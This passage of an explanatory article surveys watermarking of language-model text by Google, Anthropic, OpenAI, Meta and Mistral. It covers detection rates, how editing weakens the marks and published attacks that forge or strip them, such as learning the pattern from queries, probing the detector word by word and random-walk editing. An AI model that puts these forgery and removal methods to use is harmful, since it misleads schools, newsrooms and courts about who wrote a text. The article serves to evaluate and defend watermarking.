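However, a provider marks its text with one particular key, not an average over all keys. The same four tokens therefore give every user the same scores, and "windy" has the same advantage each time. This could trap the model in a loop, so the software switches the watermark off when a four-token window recurs within an answer.

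Dathathri and colleagues chose a setting in which the software does not keep a record of windows from earlier answers, and they acknowledge that this makes answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied. Keeping a longer record would reduce this effect but make the mark harder to detect and the computation more complex. The loss of variety hardly matters to someone who wants one email, but according to Blopig, it is worth measuring for scientists who generate many candidate sequences and choose among them.

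The distortion-free property also doesn't guarantee that the watermark can be detected. A provider using the green-list watermark can raise the bonus δ to compensate for predictable text or expected editing. A distortion-free watermark has no equivalent setting, so the model's uncertainty limits how strong the mark can be.

### The trial on Gemini users

Google tested how the watermark affected response quality by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

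These figures reflect only the responses that users chose to rate, but a trial of this size would probably still have shown a noticeable decline in the quality of ordinary answers. It could not show the loss of variety, because a user who sees one answer cannot tell how similar other people's answers were. The trial also did not test detection.

In a smaller controlled study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Scores on standard benchmarks did not differ significantly either, whereas one green-list scheme had lowered a small Qwen model's score on programming problems by about nine percentage points.

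### Detection by length and entropy

The paper's detection results come from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, all much smaller than the models behind Gemini or Claude. The three models answered questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that call for explanations several sentences long. Dathathri and colleagues used human-written answers to set the false-positive rate at 1%.

Detection improved with length. Omidi and colleagues reported a detection rate of 85% for unedited 400-token answers by Gemma 7B, compared with 73% for Aaronson's method, the best earlier one in this category. The better method still missed about one answer in seven, even on text that suits a watermark fairly well.

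Dathathri and colleagues varied the entropy by changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. If two words have probabilities of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1, they have 90% and 10% at 0.5. By the formula for the expected score, this change reduces the first round's excess over 0.5 from 0.094 to 0.045, so a text of such choices must be about four times as long to give the same evidence. SynthID-Text outperformed Aaronson's method most clearly at low temperatures, and the two were nearly equal at high temperatures.

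Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to have less uncertainty (entropy) in their next-word predictions, and that training on human feedback can reduce it further. The 85% may therefore overstate how well the same method works on a current Gemini or Claude model. They also describe a detector that avoids some wrong verdicts by giving none on uncertain texts. It can reach 95% detection at a 1% false-positive rate on the rest, but some users get no verdict.

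Editing weakens the mark as quickly as it weakens a green-list watermark with a four-token window, so replacing one token in eight at random leaves about half the signal. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says the mark holds up well under cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing. It also says that confidence can fall greatly when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text, and that the technique is not built to stop motivated adversaries directly.

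Jovanović and colleagues report that paraphrasing reduced the AUC to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens in the Nature paper's own test. If detection scores for marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would catch only about 6% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Outside studies, including *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025), also found that paraphrasing and back-translation weaken detection.

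### Which text carries the mark

In July 2026, Anthropic and about 190 other organisations signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. As of December 2026, Anthropic's support page lists 19 models that watermark their text, from the old Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2. These models watermark text in the Claude apps, Claude Code and the developer API, and also when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

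European law prompted the change, but Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". The legal commentary *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* notes that users cannot turn it off. Text can easily cross borders, so a watermark limited to European customers would also have missed much of the Claude-written text that Europeans read.

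Anthropic states that neither the mark nor the key contains information about the user, their organisation or their conversations. This fits the basic method, in which the scores depend only on the key and the preceding words. If two people each ask Claude for a cover letter, both letters carry the same kind of mark, which a detector can use to link them to Claude but not to the person who requested them.

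Like other watermarks, Claude's is sparse in factual passages and code, where the wording often has to be exact. In code, Anthropic expects to find it mainly in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. A programmer who deletes the comments may therefore remove much of the watermark without changing the executable code.

On six of the 19 models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), text may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p. The top_k setting limits the model to the k most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of p. Lowering any of the three settings leaves less choice for a watermark to use, though Anthropic does not say whether this explains the problem. Products that other companies built on these older models could therefore produce unmarked text unintentionally.

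Google has been less clear about which of its own text is watermarked. Its 2024 announcement covered the Gemini app and website, and Jovanović and colleagues found no reliable evidence of a watermark in text from the Gemini 1.5 API that year. In 2026 a developer started a thread on Google's forum titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. Google first replied that API text had no watermark and that none was planned. A later reply corrected this and confirmed that API text does carry one. Google does not publish when it began watermarking each model's output, so a negative result for older API text could mean that the model did not yet watermark its output.

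### Missing error rates

Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing and none to survive if every word is replaced, but most real revision falls between the two. It also says on its support page that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing may leave no detectable mark. Anthropic says only that the key works with "a few words that come before", and it has not published the window size, the number of rounds or the scoring method. If Claude's watermark also uses a window of four tokens, changing an eighth of the words would quadruple the length of text needed for detection.

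Neither Anthropic nor Google has published a false-positive or detection rate for the detector it uses on its deployed models. The figures in the Nature paper are for small models in laboratory settings. OpenAI's published figures show that a provider can release such numbers.

Nobody outside the two companies can say how long a passage must be for a reliable result, or how many watermarked texts the detectors miss after ordinary editing. The false alarm rate is also unknown. A company can choose a threshold that should give one false alarm in 100,000 texts, but only a test on human writing can confirm that rate. Blopig calls for such a test on scientific papers, where repeated phrases in tables, citation lists and standard descriptions of methods could make the calculated rate too low.

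Even a detector that reports a probability would need explaining, because the probability depends on how common marked texts are among those checked. The Bayesian score in the Nature paper takes the proportion of marked texts from its training data. If half the training texts were marked and the detector gives an essay a 99% probability of being marked, the same evidence would support a probability of only 50% at a university where one in a hundred of the essays checked is marked.

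## Forged watermarks and the conflict with robustness

A detector's false-positive rate measures only accidental matches, not text that someone has deliberately made to score high. Someone could forge Google's watermark in a racist pamphlet or a false accusation, and the detector's result would then indicate that Gemini wrote it.

A forged watermark can get a company blamed for text its model never wrote. Some watermark designs also hide a customer number in the text, and Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, point out that a forger could use these to incriminate a particular customer. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, mention that forgery can also serve as an excuse. After one proven forgery, a provider whose model did write something defamatory can claim that the watermark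 was forged, and every later positive result is open to the same objection.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

The easiest way to forge watermarked text is to edit a genuine watermarked passage. Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer that includes the sentence "The auditors found no evidence that the mayor took bribes", and someone changes "no" to "clear". With a context window of four tokens, this edit disrupts the watermark at five positions at most. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 200-token passages had an average detection score of 8.4. Losing five positions would lower that to about 8.2, still more than double the usual threshold. The detector would correctly find the watermark, and readers would conclude that the model accused the mayor.

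Pang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). They took answers with a green-list watermark from Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model, and had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each to make it false or reverse its meaning. Of the altered texts, 94% still scored above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 92 were fluent and contained false or opposite statements. A forger needs one answer from the watermarked model but doesn't need access to the key or the detector.

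*No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which three changes to a passage on early computers make the ENIAC 1,000 times slower than its rivals instead of faster, and date the word "computer" to 1445 instead of 1945. The watermark detection score falls from 4.93 to 4.36. In another test, Pang and colleagues inserted offensive words at random, and they could add more than 20% of the original length to the median text before the detector stopped finding the watermark. The more robust the watermark, the more they could insert.

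A stricter detection threshold does not separate forgery from copy-editing, because correcting a date and falsifying one are edits of the same size. An ordinary digital signature would expose the change from "no" to "clear" in the sentence about the mayor, but it would also fail when an editor adds a comma. A watermark designed to survive the added comma will therefore survive the changed word too, unless the detector can distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones.

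### Learning the pattern from outside

To watermark entirely new text, a forger has to learn something about the watermark's pattern. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, at ETH Zurich, put green-list watermarks on Llama 2 models and then acted as outsiders who knew which scheme was in use and could query the models, but had neither the key nor a detector. They estimated which words the watermark made more likely from 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and used that estimate to steer another open-weight model's writing.

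A forgery counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated its quality highly enough and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 identified it as watermarked. More than 80% of forgeries succeeded against the watermark variant that earlier researchers had considered safe. Forging worked just as well for answers to harmful requests, even though the larger of the two watermarked models had refused all of them.

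The estimate also helps with removal, because a paraphraser can use it to avoid the favoured words. In December 2024, Jovanović and colleagues applied the same methods to SynthID-Text with its published default settings, running it on their own copy of Llama 2 rather than on Gemini. The table combines the two sets of results for Llama-2-7B. The forged texts averaged about 450 tokens, and the texts used to test removal averaged about 1,000.

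| Watermark | Successful forgery | Removal by a paraphraser alone | Removal with the learned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, one-token window | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| Green list, variant where one token in the window sets the list | 81% | 2% | 90% |
| Green list, three-token window | 54% | 79% | 98% |
| SynthID-Text, four-token window | 4% | over 90% | nearly 100% |

A paraphraser alone is best at removing the watermarks that are hardest to forge. Researchers had concluded from this that a provider could make a watermark harder to remove by accepting weaker protection against forgery. The last column shows that this doesn't work against someone who has learned the pattern, since that person can remove all four watermarks.

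Most of SynthID-Text's resistance to forgery comes from its wider window, which alone reduced the forger's success rate to 15%. Adding the tournament lowered the rate to 9%, and leaving repeated windows unmarked lowered it to 4%. Tripling the number of queries to 90,000, at a cost of roughly $126 at the same prices, raised the rate back to 15%. Using the Bayesian detector then reduced it to 5%, because that detector partly detects the marked model's style and a forger writes with a different model.

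Other tests of SynthID-Text are hard to compare with these. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still detected 85–91% of SynthID-Text's watermarked texts after paraphrasing. But they used a window of one preceding token instead of four and a false-positive rate ten times as high, so their result does not apply to Google's default settings. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* reports that copy-and-paste modifications also weaken the watermark. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang defeated the plain-average detector by exploiting its weakness to additional tournament rounds.

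The 4% comes from a method built for green lists, and forging now needs much less data. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) forged six other watermarks with only 100 pairs of texts and no detector. Their highest success rate was 62%, on a distortion-free scheme where an older method had reached about 6% with 10,000 pairs. They did not test SynthID-Text, so its resistance to newer methods is unknown.

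### Several keys and restricted detectors

A provider can alternate between several keys, so that an outsider who collects answers sees a mixture of patterns. When Pang and colleagues tried the ETH method against a green-list watermark, forgery succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three and almost never with more than seven. However, the mixture is close to what the model would write without a watermark, so someone who repeats the same query often enough can recover its unwatermarked output. Removing the watermark this way succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with more than seven.

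Using several keys also makes false alarms more likely, because the detector tries each one and unmarked text gets more chances to score high. The threshold therefore has to rise. Several keys don't guarantee protection against forgery either. Jovanović and colleagues report that they could still forge a watermark when several keys were in use, though they allowed their forger more queries than Pang and colleagues did.

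Access to the detector matters even more. If the detector returns a score, a forger can write a text word by word and keep the choices that raise the score. Pang and colleagues forged 85–98% of texts this way, depending on the watermark, and removed the mark from 96–100%. Each token took about three queries or fewer, so a 200-token text needs at most about 600. Limiting queries per account slows this only if the provider also checks identities, since a forger can otherwise open many accounts.

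Pang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the detector's score. They computed the noise from the text and a secret key, so repeating a query returns the same noisy score and an attacker can't average the noise out. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced forgery that relied on querying the detector to zero, while detection accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. It did much less to prevent removal, because even poorly informed word choices weaken the watermark.

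Anthropic currently limits its text detector to some business customers and to eligible organisations such as regulators, newsrooms, researchers and schools. It plans to widen access, which would make the watermark more useful to the public, but a forger could use any user's account to get the feedback that the noise is meant to hide.

### Finding forgeries in the text

The evidence on multiple keys and noisy scores dates from 2024. Researchers have since tested defences that look for signs of forgery in the text itself. Gloaguen and colleagues, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2025, use the fact that a forger has seen only some combinations of words. Forged text therefore tends to contain favoured words after common phrases, where the forger could learn the pattern, while in genuine watermarked text the key works equally well after rare phrases.

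The test detected between 16% and 62% of forgeries at 500 tokens, depending on the watermark and forging method, and more than 90% at 3,000 tokens, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine texts. An investigator can reach 3,000 tokens by pooling several texts from the same source. Jovanović and colleagues found similar traces in text with forged SynthID-Text watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that a forger who adapts while learning may avoid leaving these traces.

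The test does not cover edits to genuine text. Gloaguen and colleagues checked that it doesn't raise extra false alarms when people have edited a watermarked text. Honest editors would want this, but it means the altered sentence about the mayor would probably pass as genuine.

Watermarks attached to meaning should do better here, since "no evidence" and "clear evidence" mean opposite things. But as *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) explains, the networks that represent a sentence's meaning as numbers often miss small changes in wording that greatly change the meaning. In tests by Feng and colleagues, one meaning-based watermark exposed at most 11% of altered texts. A newer remedy trains the network to react to edits that distort the meaning and ignore other edits. *DualGuard* (2025) criticizes an earlier defence under which altered text tests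 negative. That result clears the provider but hides the tampering, which *DualGuard* is designed to detect and trace.

### Signatures and fragile marks

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, describes a way to embed a cryptographic signature in generated text. The model writes a short opening, and the software signs it with the provider's private key. The model then embeds the signature in the text that follows by regenerating each short stretch until a public formula converts it into the matching bits of the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, without asking the provider.

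Each signature took up about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the method cannot protect an email or most school essays. Detection is guaranteed only if an unbroken stretch of twice that length survives. The proof rules out only forgeries that copy no genuine stretch as long as the signed opening, which was 16 or 32 characters in the experiments. The signature does not certify the text after the opening, although a casual edit there will normally break it.

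Bileve, an earlier scheme that Feng and colleagues tested, signs only the first 44 tokens and uses the next 512 to carry the signature. It also failed on 91% of unedited texts, because splitting the text back into tokens did not always reproduce the model's original tokens.

Feng and colleagues put two watermarks into every token. The first is robust: it depends on only one preceding token, so it survives most edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so changing a word spoils it from that point on. The detector reports a text as intact if it finds both watermarks, and as tampered with if it finds only the robust one. In tests on two small models, this method caught 89.5–100% of altered texts while wrongly flagging 1% of intact ones. No single watermark caught more than 23.1% of altered texts. After paraphrasing, the robust watermark was still detectable in 79–92% of texts.

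Some of these tests replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random. In the others, a language model reversed the text's sentiment while changing at most a set share of the words, with limits from 5% to 30%. Feng and colleagues do not report separately how often the scheme catches a single changed word, as in the sentence about the mayor. An edit near the end leaves most of the fragile mark in place and may go undetected, while a corrected typo in the first line can produce a report of tampering. Readers can take such a report as a warning not to rely on the exact wording, but the scheme cannot distinguish a correction from an edit meant to deceive.

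### What a positive result is worth

The value of a positive result depends on who had a reason to forge the watermark. Suppose a detector finds 80% of a provider's texts and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 others. A positive result is then 80,000 times as likely for the provider's text as for someone else's. If 1 in 1,000 of the other texts is a successful forgery, the ratio falls to about 800, and making accidental false alarms rarer barely improves it. If 1 in 10 is a forgery, as could happen where people stand to win damages, the ratio is only 8. These forgery rates are invented for illustration.

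A student has little reason to put Claude's watermark on their own essay, so a school can mostly disregard forgery. But using Claude to proofread or translate an essay can leave the same watermark. A positive result is therefore a good reason to ask about drafts and permitted help, but it does not show whether the student cheated.

A newsroom should be more suspicious when it receives a shocking answer supposedly written by a chatbot, because the sender may want to harm the chatbot's provider. Even if the watermark is genuine, the editor needs the original conversation or a matching copy in the provider's records before attributing a particular sentence to the model.

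Courts often have to decide that kind of question, since one word can make a statement defamatory. Anthropic itself calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", and Pang and colleagues advise against using a robust watermark alone as proof of authenticity. The provider also has an interest in the outcome, and Fairoze and colleagues argue that a company accused of generating a text should not test it. With a secret-key watermark, a court would need an independent expert with access to the detector, and a record of the original wording from someone who does not benefit from the change.

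## OpenAI's textGrain and Mistral's Keyrings

Google and Anthropic have not published error rates for their deployed detectors. Three other companies published detection figures for their own watermarks in 2026: Meta in May and October, OpenAI in October, and Mistral, a French AI company, in December. OpenAI, which had put off releasing a text watermark for nearly four years, included a test on edited text.

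### OpenAI's long hesitation

In 2023, OpenAI withdrew a classifier for machine-written text, citing its "low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age. By then it had already built a watermark prototype, which internal documents seen by the Wall Street Journal described as "99.9% effective", Search Engine Journal reports. That figure means little without a passage length and a false-positive rate.

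Customers were a further obstacle. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes two surveys from April 2023. In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users thought that such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. In public, OpenAI gave different reasons, with a spokesperson quoted by BTW Media mentioning circumvention and possible harm to groups such as non-English speakers.

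Willison concluded that a watermark would be ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could switch to another company's model. The EU's AI Act weakened the argument about competition by placing the same duty on every provider in the European market.

OpenAI's rollout is mostly limited to the EU, where the law applies. Rijo reports that the company is marking ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users there, while API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for some models. OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". An essay ChatGPT writes for a student in Canada will therefore normally test negative, even if nobody has edited it.

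### How textGrain tilts a choice

Nine researchers from OpenAI, the University of Pennsylvania and Yale describe the method in a technical report, *textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*. They start from a weakness in Aaronson's rule. Under a fixed key, the same preceding words always lead to the same next word, so a user who repeats a prompt gets an identical answer.

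In textGrain, the key influences the choice of word but doesn't determine it. Xiang Li, the report's first author, gave a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview by 樊 (2026) in China Science Daily. Suppose the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70% and lower "cold" to 30%, and the other half do the opposite. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its 50% probability, but any single key favours one word, and someone who has that key can look for the bias. In 200 such choices, the favoured word would appear about 140 times instead of 100, nearly six standard deviations above chance.

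Tilting a 50/50 choice to 70/30 lowers its entropy, a measure of randomness, from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the key removes 12% of the randomness in the model's choice of that word. Aaronson's rule removes all of it. textGrain sets this share with an entropy budget, β, which ranges from 0 (no watermark) to 1. A larger budget makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes repeated answers more alike.

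Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) prove in *TextSeal2* that no distortion-free watermark can produce more evidence per token than the entropy it removes.

A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so the software works with groups of words. In *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), the Chinese technology site Machine Heart (机器之心) gives an example from the technical report in which the text so far is "The morning was" and the model has six possible next words.

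1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the words into blocks at random.
2. They also produce a table of random scores, with one row for each block and m columns. The software spreads each block's probability over the columns, putting as much as the budget allows into cells with favourable scores.
3. The key picks one column, which sets new probabilities for the blocks.
4. The software draws a block at random, and then a word from that block according to the model's original proportions.

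| Block | Model's probability | Probability in the chosen column |
|---|---|---|
| warm (30%), calm (10%) | 40% | 4% |
| cold (25%), sunny (10%) | 35% | 69% |
| mild (15%), bright (10%) | 25% | 27% |

In this column, "cold" rises from 25% to 49% and "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. The entropy of the next word drops from 2.43 to 1.96 bits, a loss of about a fifth. Another column could lose more or less entropy, because β limits only the average loss.

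Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee write step 2 as an optimisation problem. The software chooses the joint probability π(b, j) of each block b and column j so as to maximise

Σ π(b, j) G(b, j),

where G is the table of scores. Each row must add up to the block's original probability, each column must add up to 1/m, and the average loss of entropy must not exceed β times the entropy of the next word. The condition on the rows makes the tilts cancel, since a block that loses probability in one column has to gain it in the others.

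The detector rebuilds the blocks, the table and the column from the key. It then looks up the score for the block that contains the actual word, converts the score to a number Y between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − Y) over the whole text, as Aaronson's detector does.

### Detection before and after editing

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI describes the detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

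A formula for Aaronson's rule shows how steep that drop can be. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give the expected score of a marked text of T tokens as at least

T + 0.645 H,

where H is the text's total entropy in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of them). Unmarked text scores T on average, with a standard deviation of √T. If 200 tokens contain one bit of entropy each, the mark adds at least 89 points, or 6.3 standard deviations. At a fifth of a bit each, the guaranteed gain is only 1.3, well below the 2.3 that a 1% false-positive rate requires. A mathematical derivation can easily be that predictable, and textGrain gives up some of even this signal to keep answers varied.

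To test editing, OpenAI replaced words in 400-token passages with synonyms. 樊 reports that the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were changed, and to 17% when 25% were. If the scores follow a bell curve, these rates imply that the average score fell to about 73% of its original value at 10% replacement and 37% at 25%. A green-list watermark with a context window of two or three tokens would lose its signal about as fast.

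Shorter passages start with less signal. If the score of a 200-token passage shrinks in the same proportions, detection would fall from 80% to about 50% after 10% of the words have changed, and to about 12% after 25%. Such a passage has roughly 150 words, so replacing fifteen of them with synonyms would be enough to make the detector miss the watermark about half the time.

OpenAI lists translation, rewriting and cutting among the causes of missed marks, but 樊 gives detection rates only for synonym substitution. Rewording by another model changes far more than a quarter of the words, so the 17% figure is probably optimistic for that case. Li sees textGrain as useful mainly against people who copy and paste a model's output unchanged.

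Part of the loss comes from textGrain's design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compare textGrain with Aaronson's rule on texts that are both predictable and heavily edited. Suppose a text has n tokens, editing leaves the mark on a share n^(−p) of them, and the model gives all tokens other than the most likely one a combined probability of n^(−q). For very long texts, a detector can find Aaronson's mark when 2p + q < 1, but textGrain's only when 2p + 2q < 1.

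In a 10,000-token text where the most likely word always has a 90% probability, q is 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, Aaronson's mark must survive at about 320 positions and textGrain's at about 1,000. If the text is unpredictable, q is 0 and both marks must survive at about 100.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the difference to the fixed number of columns, not to the randomness that textGrain preserves. With m columns, no key can raise a word's probability more than m-fold. Aaronson's rule can raise a word's probability from 1% to 100%, and a few such words are strong evidence of a watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also describe a detector that uses the same token scores as OpenAI's but misses fewer marked texts as texts get longer. OpenAI could adopt it without changing how ChatGPT generates text.

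### TextSeal and Keyrings

Meta and Mistral both build on Aaronson's rule and restore variety by using more than one key. Meta's TextSeal picks one of two secret keys at random for each token. The detector has no record of which key was used, so it averages the token's scores under both. Only one of the two scores contains signal, so averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. The detector therefore needs twice as much text as one given the right key for each token.

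To offset some of this loss, TextSeal's detector gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. It uses a smaller language model to estimate which tokens these were, because the original probabilities are no longer available.

TextSeal2, from October, combines the two keys' random numbers into one set before choosing the word, and then mixes in fresh randomness. The detector has only one set to check. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its detection rate on 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's, depending on the model.

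Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a detector and a watermark for which the provider holds a number of keyrings, each with several keys. The software secretly picks one keyring for each request, so someone who repeats a prompt will usually get a different keyring and therefore a different answer. Mistral tested up to 64 keyrings. A detector that simply tried all 64 in turn would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 64,000 per keyring to keep the overall rate at 0.1%. Using many keys may also make the watermark easier to remove, as Pang and colleagues found for green lists.

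TextOrca weights the tokens and reports a p-value. Mistral has proved that this p-value is conservative, meaning that the true probability that unmarked text would score that high is no greater than the one reported. TextOrca detected 91–95% of marked texts in 256-token outputs from the model ML4, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It can also score other companies' watermarks, and it found more marked answers in TextSeal's output than Meta's own detector did.

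### Which figures can be compared

A provider can raise its detection rate by letting the key determine more of the wording, so a fair comparison has to hold constant the variety of the answers as well as the model, the length and the threshold. Sander and colleagues at Meta did this for five watermarks, including the four below. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer the ELI5 questions that Google also used, and measured detection on unedited 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

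| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% ± 3 | 50% ± 2 |
| TextSeal | 81% ± 1 | 71% ± 2 |
| textGrain | 89% ± 4 | 67% ± 4 |
| TextSeal2 | 91% ± 2 | 89% ± 1 |

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens at a time. The large model checks the drafted tokens at once, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and writes the next token itself. The tokens written by the large model made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments. A simple implementation leaves them unmarked or marks them with a different key from the drafted tokens, while TextSeal2 uses the same keys for both. OpenAI's method for marking them raised textGrain's rate to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting and checking.

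In ordinary generation, SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 are too close to rank. This fits OpenAI's statement that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID, though Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures. Mistral, like OpenAI, placed its own watermark at the top. In its test at matched variety, Keyrings outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 on ML4 and two Qwen models.

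Rates from different companies' tests can't be ranked at all:

| Watermark and tester | Text | Tokens | False-positive rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, tested by OpenAI | psychology passages | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, tested by Meta | ELI5 answers by Qwen3.5-9B | 200 | 0.1% | 89% |
| Keyrings, tested by Mistral | outputs of ML4 | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

The first two rows concern the same watermark at the same length. Meta detected it more often than OpenAI did, despite allowing only a tenth as many false positives. If the scores follow a bell curve, OpenAI's 80% would fall to roughly 53% at Meta's false-positive rate. The gap between 53% and 89% must come from differences in the model, the kind of text and the strength of the watermark, and from Meta's reimplementation of it. This gap is far larger than the one between textGrain and TextSeal2 in Meta's test,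 so Mistral's 91–95% does not show that Keyrings is better than the watermark in ChatGPT.

Mistral's and Meta's rates in these tables are for unedited text, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 66% or 17% either. The 92% and 17% rates in OpenAI's editing test can be compared with each other, because only the amount of editing changed.

### Replication, mixed documents and false alarms

Competitors have tested each other's methods, a partial form of replication. Meta ran its own version of textGrain on a small open-weight model, and Mistral tested textGrain and TextSeal2. But neither company repeated OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT's text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's analysis is mathematical, and they work at the same university as several of textGrain's designers. Meta has published its code and OpenAI plans to do the same, so researchers without a product of their own will be able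 to check the methods. Measuring the deployed watermark's performance also requires access to OpenAI's detector, which is limited to approved applicants.

Meta tested TextSeal on one kind of mixed authorship, in which only some stretches of a document are marked. The detector searches for those stretches, and it still found them with high confidence when the document was ten times as long as the marked text. This would help with an essay that contains a few pasted paragraphs. Sentences that a person and a model have revised in turn are a different problem. OpenAI warns that its watermark cannot show how much of a text is human work, and Li explains that the detector measures only the statistical relation between the words and the key.

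The false-positive rates are targets or calculations. OpenAI published its 1% figure on the day it opened applications for the detector, so it cannot reflect everyday use. Sander and colleagues checked that TextSeal's p-values are well calibrated on unmarked text, and Mistral had its guarantees checked by computer in the proof language Lean. A proof of the formula can't replace a count of false alarms on real human writing.

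The detection rates of 80% and 95% for English psychology passages also do not show how often the detector would find the mark in Chinese text. Li says that OpenAI's English settings cannot simply be carried over to Chinese, where the entropy budget and other parameters would need retuning. Meta collected 6,000 comparisons in five languages and found no perceptible loss of quality, but that test did not measure detection.

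## The proof that a capable editor can remove any strong watermark

Each detection rate so far applies to one watermark and one kind of edit, so these results don't rule out a more robust design. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark of any design is guaranteed to survive an editor who can judge a text's quality and make small changes that preserve it.

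### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of edits, such as copying and pasting, or changes to at most a tenth of the words. The theorem rules out only strong watermarks.

"Worse" here means worse as an answer to the prompt. An edited essay can reach a different conclusion from the original, as long as it would earn the same grade. The editor therefore has more freedom than a paraphraser, who has to keep the meaning.

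The proof makes two assumptions:

- The editor can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer as the original. They don't have to recognise anything better than what the marked model writes.
- The editor can make small random changes, a fair share of which keep the quality, and a chain of such changes can lead from any acceptable text to any other.

The editor doesn't need to have the key or the detector, or to know which watermark the provider uses. Their language model can be much weaker than the one that wrote the text.

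### A random walk over acceptable texts

Every acceptable answer to a prompt can be pictured as a point on a map, with a line between two points if one small change turns one text into the other. The editor starts at the watermarked text and makes a random change. If the change lowers the quality, they undo it. Otherwise, they continue from the new text. Repeating this produces a random walk.

The walk works like shuffling cards. After enough shuffles, the deck's order no longer depends on its starting order. Likewise, after enough changes, the chance of arriving at any particular text no longer depends on the marked text. The number of steps this takes is called the mixing time. The editor chose the changes without knowing the key, so the final text is as unrelated to the key as a text by someone else, and the detector will flag it only at its false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly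 flags 1% of unmarked texts will miss the edited one about 99% of the time.

In the basic version of the theorem, the editor succeeds with a probability of about

(1 − ε)/2,

where ε is the false-positive rate. The number of attempted changes is at most proportional to t/p, where t is the mixing time and p is the share of changes that keep the quality. With ε = 1%, the probability is 49.5%. The factor of one half appears because this version guarantees the walk only for marked texts of at least median quality. A fuller version extends the assumption to weaker texts and comes close to 1 − ε.

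Some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. Neither the provider nor the editor can vary that answer, so it can't contain a watermark.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024), a paper on image watermarks, proves the related result that no watermarking scheme can at once reliably detect its own marks, almost never flag unmarked images, remain undetectable without the key, and survive every change that preserves quality.

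### What the experiment removed

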